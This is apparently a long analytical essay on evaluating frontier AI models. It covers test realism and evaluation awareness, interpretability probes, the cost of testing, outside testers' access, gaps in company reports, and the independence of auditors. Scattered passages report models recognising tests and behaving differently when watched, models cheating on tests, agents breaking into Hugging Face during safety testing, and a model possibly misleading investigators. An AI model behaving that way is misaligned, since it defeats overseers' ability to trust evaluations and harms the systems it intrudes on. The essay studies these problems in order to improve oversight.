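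Better engineering wouldn't make rare situations more common. In its comparison of the two approaches, OpenAI limits the replay method to risks above a certain frequency. For GPT-5.4, the researchers set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. On a service handling 3 billion messages a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold would happen almost 90,000 times daily. A random sample of ordinary work also contains few chances to do something catastrophic, so testers have to invent them, and invented scenes look like tests. Real accidents can supply better material, but only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in long-running models, and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

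Agents are harder to test this way than chatbots, because they read files, run programs and send requests to other computers. Testers can't always reconstruct everything an agent might touch, and if they connect an unreleased model to live systems, the test can do damage. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They then showed a judge model a real run and an imitated one and had it pick the real one. When the imitator had no extra information, the judge picked wrongly only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised that to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the difference.

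Later results suggest that this realism is hard to maintain as models improve. OpenAI used the same approach on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to how often a judge model mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one, which was 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a simulation that often fools Sol may not fool a more capable model. More reassuringly, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, although this doesn't rule out awareness that the models didn't write down.

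Realistic tests also depend on access to real conversations. Developers own these and can replay millions of them. Outsiders can use public collections, which Williams and colleagues found surprisingly informative. Forecasts from conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. A developer could close the remaining gap by sharing data or running outsiders' tests for them.

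### Watching the model after release

Monitoring the agent in real use avoids the problem of making tests realistic. If the firm checks the agent's outgoing messages for leaks, it will eventually learn how often the agent leaks in practice, whatever the agent believed during the tests. However, it will learn this from actual leaks, which is tolerable when the harm is a misdirected invoice but not when it is a catastrophe.

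Reliable and permanent monitoring would make evaluation awareness less of a problem, because a model that behaves well whenever someone is watching would then behave well all the time. But the monitors must be able to catch misbehaviour, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

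Developers could also try to limit what models learn about tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of particular tests and oversight methods from training data. The proposal rests mostly on conceptual arguments so far, and experiments are under way. Removing these details might stop a model from recognising a famous test, but a capable model could still work out that it is being tested from clues in the scenario, such as an invented company with no ordinary customers.

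### Looking inside the model

Testers would depend less on realism if they could read a model's beliefs and aims from its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Interpretability* research aims to make this possible. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains an argument for this approach that he used to accept. A deceptive model can write whatever its testers want to read, but faking the computation behind the words seems much harder. If the firm could see that its agent refused a request out of concern for the client, and not because the agent suspected a test, the firm would have good reason to expect the same refusal elsewhere.

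Researchers can already do some of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. The probe scored above 0.7 in all six models studied, where 0.5 is again guessing. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, although a score near 0.7 would be far too low to certify any single answer. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the activity linked to awareness changed how models behaved in safety tests.

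Testers can use interventions like these to check whether a pass is good evidence of safe behaviour. They can run the same test twice, once normally and once with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed. If the firm's agent leaks only in the second run, its original pass was weak evidence. If it behaves well in both, the result is more convincing, provided that the intervention removed the awareness and left the rest of the model intact, which is difficult to measure.

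Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that the field can offer high reliability against very advanced AI. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the best tools for separating them make errors. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be informative, but researchers who find none may have missed one. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run that part and discard the rest. Another participant answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover.

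Running only the understood part would work in principle, but the 20–50% estimate shows how far off this was in 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect checks that may fail in different cases. He also allows for breakthroughs, especially if large numbers of AI researchers work on the problem. His pessimism is a forecast about research, so it doesn't prove that inspection must fail.

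Anthropic's recent work supports his more modest view. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from the company's behaviour audits, and a judge model scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Testers reading only the model's words could have missed some of this, so the inspection gave them a reason to distrust clean results. It didn't show what the model would have done if it had been unaware of the test.

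cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the system card on this point, because it gives almost no estimate of how far awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair criticism. Anthropic had already published experiments of this kind on earlier models, according to Li and colleagues, so the missing estimate probably says more about priorities or disclosure than about what the science allows.

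### What realism costs

A single test can in principle be fully realistic, because a language model has only its input to go on and can't distinguish a real conversation from a word-for-word copy. A developer can make such copies in bulk with only some software and computing time, and tests that use them already give much better evidence about everyday behaviour than traditional tests do.

Tests cost more when they have to respond to what the model does. In the example of the firm's agent, matching the evidence from 100 unrecognised tests takes 1,000 tests if an unsafe agent recognises 90% of them, and 10,000 if it recognises 99%. At $100 per agent task, the cost rises from $10,000 for 100 tests to $1 million for 10,000, which a frontier developer could still afford. But a more skilled model may recognise every test, and then the developer has to pay for a better simulation instead of more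 runs. Better models can help build that simulation. Testers could even use the new model to simulate its own surroundings, but they would then be relying on a system they hadn't yet shown to be safe.

Money helps least with tests of whether a model would take a rare opportunity to do serious harm. To be fully convincing, the opportunity may have to be real, with working access to important systems. Giving a model that access is risky even in a test, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during safety testing. Developers can reduce the risk by isolating the test, but this makes it somewhat less realistic. Interpretability could help by showing why a model behaved well in an obvious test, but its tools can't yet do that reliably.

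## What do developers spend on evaluation, and what do they withhold?

A frontier developer could afford most of the tests priced so far, including running 30,000 agent tasks for $3 million and having people attempt 40 tasks, each a year long, for $24 million. According to the incentive explanation, developers mostly choose not to run such tests. No leading developer appears to publish its evaluation budget, so the evidence comes from the prices of individual tests, the budgets of government institutes, and what developers disclose about their own testing.

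### The price of a test

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times, to make the results statistically credible, would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. Repetition matters for safety because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs.

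Researchers have found ways to make older question-and-answer benchmarks 100 to 200 times cheaper with little change in how models rank. For agent benchmarks, the largest cost reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. These savings help less with safety claims, because a short test can rank models correctly and still be far too small to put an upper limit on how often a rare failure happens.

People cost more than computing in some tests. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, compares models with human experts, who made 71 attempts. If every attempt took the full eight hours and the experts charged $100 an hour, their time cost about $57,000. There seems to be no public price for an uplift study in a real laboratory. If 100 beginners each worked for 300 hours at $30 an hour, their wages would come to $900,000, and the laboratory, supervisors and security could plausibly bring the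 total to several times that.

| Test or comparison | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools | Up to $2,829 |
| One agent on PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 machine learning papers | $9,500 |
| 71 eight-hour attempts by experts, at $100 an hour | $57,000 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, eight times each | $320,000 |
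| Median pivotal trial of a new drug | $19 million |
| Training one frontier language model | $50–100 million |

The drug figure comes from a 2018 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Thomas Moore and colleagues, which estimated what companies had paid for the trials behind new American drugs. The figure covers a single trial, and a new drug often needs two. There is no good comparable figure for aircraft, because manufacturers usually don't separate the cost of certification from the cost of development. The Federal Aviation Administration says certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years.

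Running one model through the nine agent benchmarks eight times costs less than a tenth of 1% of what it costs to train the model, so a frontier developer can't plausibly blame the price of standard benchmarks for leaving them out. These comparisons don't prove that AI developers spend too little on evaluation, because they may spend far more on private tests than you would estimate from public prices.

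According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, academic groups, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. A developer, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because the first to run it published a single score and kept the detailed logs. Publishing those logs would cost very little and would save everyone else money.

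*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% themselves. This may be partly because testing is expensive for outsiders, though limits on their access would have the same effect.

### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute has the larger of the two best-known government budgets. The department responsible for it lists £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the following four (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, this is meant to "maintain current operations". A flat budget will pay for fewer tests each year if tests become longer and more expensive.

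The American equivalent, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the government has given it. The British and American institutes' combined annual funding would pay for only one or two frontier training runs.

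*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, about 15,000 times the two institutes' combined budgets. Much of it will go on chips, buildings and electricity, and inspecting infrastructure doesn't need to cost as much as building it, so spending on training runs is a fairer comparison.

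The American centre has a small budget despite public support from a White House adviser and a House committee. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

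But by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office had begun informally supervising the centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. More money wouldn't fix these problems, and publishing the centre's completed research would cost almost nothing.

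### Time before release

For a developer, waiting for a test can cost far more than running it. A hypothetical company that earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to raise that by 10% would lose nearly $100 million in revenue for each week of delay. That is about 300 times the price of the largest set of agent tests in the table. Such a company might pay for an expensive test that finishes within a week but refuse a much cheaper one that takes a month.

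The best-known report of shortened testing came from the Financial Times in April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised it as saying that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety tests and now allowed days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the claim to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described a cut in resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 had received six months of testing. One current tester said of the change, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

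OpenAI answered that automated tools had made testing faster and that it tested models in nearly final form. In TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defends the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can run and mark. It helps less with expert red teaming and not at all with laboratory studies, because better software doesn't make cells grow faster or beginners work faster.

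All of these articles rely on one newspaper's unnamed sources, but later evidence points the same way. The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks were describing the industry more generally, and Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. In a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two companies said the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before release was more than two weeks, although they could also have chosen more than three or more than five weeks.

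Shorter testing also makes it harder to test the exact model that people will use. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor training changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, and that it hadn't mentioned them in the summary model card. The changes may well have been harmless, but a reader of the card couldn't have known about them.

The release date may no longer be the right deadline for outside testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after many teams inside the company were already using the model. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument. If he is right, outside testers need access well before release, when a developer has the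 most to hide from its competitors and the model is still changing from week to week.

### What testers can touch

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and that this can make their work less rigorous. The survey gives some detail. It asked for the highest level of access that any outside tester had received:

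- OpenAI and Meta had provided a version of the model without refusal training or filters. OpenAI also showed the model's chain of thought to testers who needed it.
- Google DeepMind had switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject.
- None of the three reported letting a tester train the model further or read its internal activity, although the survey offered both as answers.

The first kind of access is quite generous, but it doesn't let evaluators use the strongest elicitation methods or check the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test.

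The same three companies capped how much testers could use the model, though the caps were higher than those for ordinary customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that the limits sometimes depended on what was technically feasible. This is plausible, since a new model may be running on only a few machines, but limited access can greatly weaken the conclusion a tester can draw, even when the model and the test method stay the same. Suppose a tester can run 20 hour-long agent tasks at once. Running continuously for two weeks, the tester can complete 6,720 tasks and, if none fails, claim a failure rate below about 1 in 2,200. If four testers share that capacity for three days, each can complete only 360 tasks and, again with no failures, claim only a rate below about 1 in 120.

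Outside testing is sometimes limited by the evaluator's capacity. OpenAI offered METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate it directly because it was short of capacity and gave priority to a longer joint project. Anyone who wants more outside testing therefore has to fund more evaluators as well as press developers for access.

Test materials can be scarce too. The harder hacking test that EquiStamp was asked to build would need secret software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Forty would cost $2 million to $4 million, less than a tenth of the cost of a training run but a lot for a small evaluation company. One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, that its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. That might save the money, but the model would be looking for weaknesses in other people's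 systems, and the testers would probably need the owners' permission.

Using a purchased flaw in a test can also reveal it to the developer, if the developer logs what testers type. Google DeepMind said it didn't log outside testers' work before release, while OpenAI said it could avoid keeping data on request, where technically possible.

### Chan's argument about voluntary access

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, argues that these limits arise because evaluators depend on companies' goodwill. In most cases no law obliges a company to show an unreleased model to an outsider, so evaluators have nothing to bargain with. One who complains about a three-day window, demands more computing or publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back. Chan told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream of this problem".

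The argument is most convincing when applied to testing time. A longer testing period requires no new science and little money from the evaluator, so if testers want one and don't get it, the most likely reason is that they can't insist on it. The argument also explains why an evaluator might accept a shared connection without objecting.

Chan's argument works less well for expensive benchmarks. Buyers and sellers set the price of secret software flaws, and a law giving testers access to models wouldn't lower it. Chan could reply that governments that can require access can also require developers to pay for the test. That seems right, but the law would then have to cover payment as well as access.

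Charnock and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without defining the word. A company could claim that a few days of capped access is appropriate, and an evaluator would have little basis in the text to object. Compulsory access therefore helps only if the rules specify how many days, how many runs and which version of the model it includes.

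Chan doesn't think access would solve everything. He told Axios that models now cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, and that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. He uses voluntary access to explain the poor conditions evaluators work under, not the difficulty of the problem they work on.

### What company reports leave out

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025) reviewed the test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published for their models. His main complaint was that the companies reported scores and then declared the models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

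OpenAI ran four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting on o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called it close to saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help beginners create known biological threats. That conclusion may have been correct, but OpenAI didn't explain its reasoning or state what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

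Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. For example, if a model has a 15% chance of solving a task each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%. If a hacker can try eight times, a report that gives only the 15% makes the model look much safer than it is.

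He picked these examples because they were bad, and he admits that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples also concern models from 2025. The 2026 *AI Safety Index* credited the leading companies with testing versions of their models that don't refuse requests and with giving models proper tools, so elicitation has probably improved. But it also found that companies' danger thresholds were rarely numerical and left it unclear which evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

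Reports can also mislead by omission. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies published tests of a model either before it had protections or after, but not both. The paper also measured what four models knew about dangerous chemistry and how often each complied with harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the harmful requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have seemed equally dangerous to anyone who saw only their knowledge scores. But o1's tendency to refuse doesn't show how much harm it could do if a thief stole its weights and trained the refusals away.

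Outside testers' reports often leave out their working conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and type of access. If a report doesn't describe the access, a reader can't tell whether "we found no dangerous capability" is based on a month with an unrestricted model or an afternoon with the public one.

### The AI Safety Index

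The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest public comparison of companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded the companies on it. No company scored above a C+ overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, which covers testing. Meta received a D+ in that category, xAI received a D−, and the other four companies failed.

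The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model chosen for the index, and that almost none had brought in independent experts to check its own evaluations. The lack of uplift trials is especially significant because they are the closest ethical substitute for measuring whether a model helps someone do harm, researchers already know how to run them, and even a cost of several million dollars is a small part of a frontier developer's budget. Time is a more likely obstacle, because a trial takes months and the model would no longer be at the frontier when it ended.

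The index also describes who controls the results of outside tests. At OpenAI, evaluators can publish freely about a model once it is public, but they need the company's approval to publish findings from pre-release testing. OpenAI has the final say over its system cards, as Google DeepMind does over its model cards. This control doesn't always distort the findings. A published METR review of an OpenAI model reported that the company's changes hadn't affected METR's conclusions.

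The grades deserve some caution. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the institute acknowledges it can't verify their answers or easily distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. One of the 37 headings is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met, so the overall grade partly reflects a view on policy. That heading doesn't count towards the risk-assessment grade. The survey answers are more useful than the grades because the companies describe their own limits in them.

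### What companies do with outside findings

Testing improves safety only if somebody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tries to measure how often that happens. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 findings as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

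For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. The researchers found some sign of a government policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

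The study measures only what outsiders can confirm, so it doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, which may be sensible for a security weakness. It may also fix the fault in its next model without mentioning who found it, or have already known about it. Letting outsiders confirm more would cost almost nothing, unlike running an uplift trial. A company could publish a list of the findings it has received and mark each one as fixed, disputed or still open, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

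### The developers' reasons

Developers fund outside testing, some of it demanding. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for scheming, SecureBio for biological skills and Irregular for hacking, while the British and American government institutes ran their own tests. OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitors and the monitors' chains of thought to help it find weaknesses. Google DeepMind pays outside evaluators and says that the payments don't depend on their conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI evidently sees some benefit to itself in outside testing, since its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes protection against blind spots among the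 reasons for it.

The industry, through the Frontier Model Forum (2025), supports outside testing "where appropriate", provided it is secure and fits its purpose. Security is a serious concern because a model without refusal training will answer almost anything, so each additional person who can use it adds a risk of leaks. Published details of how a tester drew out dangerous biological knowledge could also help someone else obtain it.

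*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a related tension between giving evaluators enough access and protecting the developer's trade secrets. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them. Technical methods that hide each side's secrets from the other could ease the problem, but for now the two sides usually rely on a confidentiality agreement, which the developer normally drafts.

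Competition may be the hardest reason to dismiss. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they have to justify with steadily better models. Long testing delays would make that harder. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative. Developers have some reason to be careful, because a serious accident could bring lawsuits, but the gains from releasing early are more certain and come sooner.

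Each of these reasons explains some of what developers withhold. Security can justify keeping attack methods secret, and technical limits can justify a temporary cap on use. Competition explains the short testing windows, though it doesn't make them safe. But none of these reasons requires a company to hide how many days a tester had, how many attempts the model got at each task, or what score would have stopped the release. Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results, while better elicitation and real accountability would cost more. He is right about the financial cost, but the explanation may still create a risk for the company, because once it names the score at which it would hold back a model, others can tell when it breaks its word.

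## Does it matter who pays for evaluation and who sees the results?

Incentives can affect what anyone knows about a model, as well as what companies disclose. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so its reports may be wrong. Good evaluation methods are also expensive to develop and useful to everyone, which gives each company a reason to leave the work to others. If companies keep their results secret, other researchers can't build on them. If these effects are large, incentives cause some of the gaps in knowledge that seem to come from immature science.

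### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the average fee of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) was less than it cost to take the measurements properly.

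Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
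3. They sent independent engineers to repeat 20% of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it when measured again. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the change didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

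Emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The size of the drop is less certain, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. With repeat measurements alone, for example, auditors would still hope that a reputation for leniency would get them rehired. But the repeat measurements don't have to be frequent. If each reading has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who invents one reading at each of 15 plants has about a 96% chance of facing at least one check.

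### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit-rating agencies have more reputation to lose than a small audit firm. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, tested whether payment influenced the agencies anyway. Until 1974, Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970.

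The researchers compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so a general change in the bond market couldn't explain the result. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to match Moody's. Jiang and colleagues estimated the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from leniency, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

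This shows that payment changed the ratings. It doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, concludes that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. This suggests that the agencies ranked the securities sensibly, but they could still have rated all of them too generously.

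### How far the evidence applies to AI

An AI evaluator that wants another contract or invitation has much the same motive for leniency as an auditor in Gujarat.

The remedy is harder to transfer to AI, because there is a known correct method for measuring pollution. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same technology and procedures, so the researchers could treat a gap between their readings as the auditor's error and adjust the auditor's pay. Bond ratings have no such method, but people can compare them with defaults over the following years. Nobody has a correct method for measuring how likely a model is to help with a biological attack, and waiting for an attack is not an acceptable way to check.

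An AI evaluator can therefore be lenient without lying. It can stop trying new elicitation methods a week early, or treat an ambiguous transcript as harmless. If a second evaluator reached a harsher conclusion, the first could say, perhaps truthfully, that experts disagree. So the lack of a settled method probably makes the conflict of interest both more harmful and harder to prove.

Some parts of an evaluation have right answers, such as the number of leaks in the accountancy firm's test logs. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests and check that the evaluator tested the version the developer released. This would catch invented or careless results, but not a lenient overall judgement.

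### Who pays AI evaluators, and who chooses them

Most of METR's funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. It also gets money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's Beth Barnes writes that it still has to compete with those companies for staff, because the people needed to assess the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments might otherwise work for them. Other evaluators accept developers' money. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists paid work for xAI on model evaluations in 2025 and a small benchmark project for Anthropic in 2024.

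METR accepts free use of companies' models. When it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of credits, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read more than 70,000 messages between about 1,200 agents. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

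Developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It used those criteria to select METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The criteria are sensible, but they still let the developer choose who evaluates it, as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors.

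| Change in the Gujarat trial | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None; developers mostly choose their own evaluators |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Donations and public money for some evaluators, developers' fees for others |
| Unannounced repeat measurements | No routine scheme |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None, and no agreed measure of accuracy |

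New laws may change part of this. TNW reports that California's legislature passed a bill requiring the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, and MLex (2026) reports that the governor approved two bills on outside audits and assessments of AI. Certification will probably do little by itself, since Gujarat's auditors were also certified. The European Union has gone further on selection by appointing 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, and developers have no say in who sits on it. If the panel issues an alert about a dangerous model, the European Commission can investigate.

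*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a compromise in which non-profit auditors would take money from companies, governments and donors, without depending on any single funder or allowing companies on their boards. This would weaken the financial pressure on evaluators, but it wouldn't help an evaluator that can't do its job unless a particular company grants it access.

### The charges against the evaluators' independence

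Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the field's overall structure. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks an outsider clearly would, just as they would if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspect oil companies.

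A few days later, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer at the time. The question doesn't cover a job that ended last month or an offer for next month, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. One person on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No".

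The standard also doesn't expressly stop a developer's rival from controlling an evaluator. OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded evaluator. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake would also more plausibly make an evaluator too harsh than too lenient.

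Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR also lacks the staff and authority to act as a check. It has about 35 employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges adds that METR's free tokens are worth money and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges also notes that $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The point about authority seems the most serious, and it is similar to Chan's argument about goodwill. METR presumably spends its free tokens on research, so they don't enrich anyone there.

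Working inside a company may also change how evaluators feel about it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the technology law scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls the embedded arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Auditors probably can't get that access without some risk of befriending the staff.

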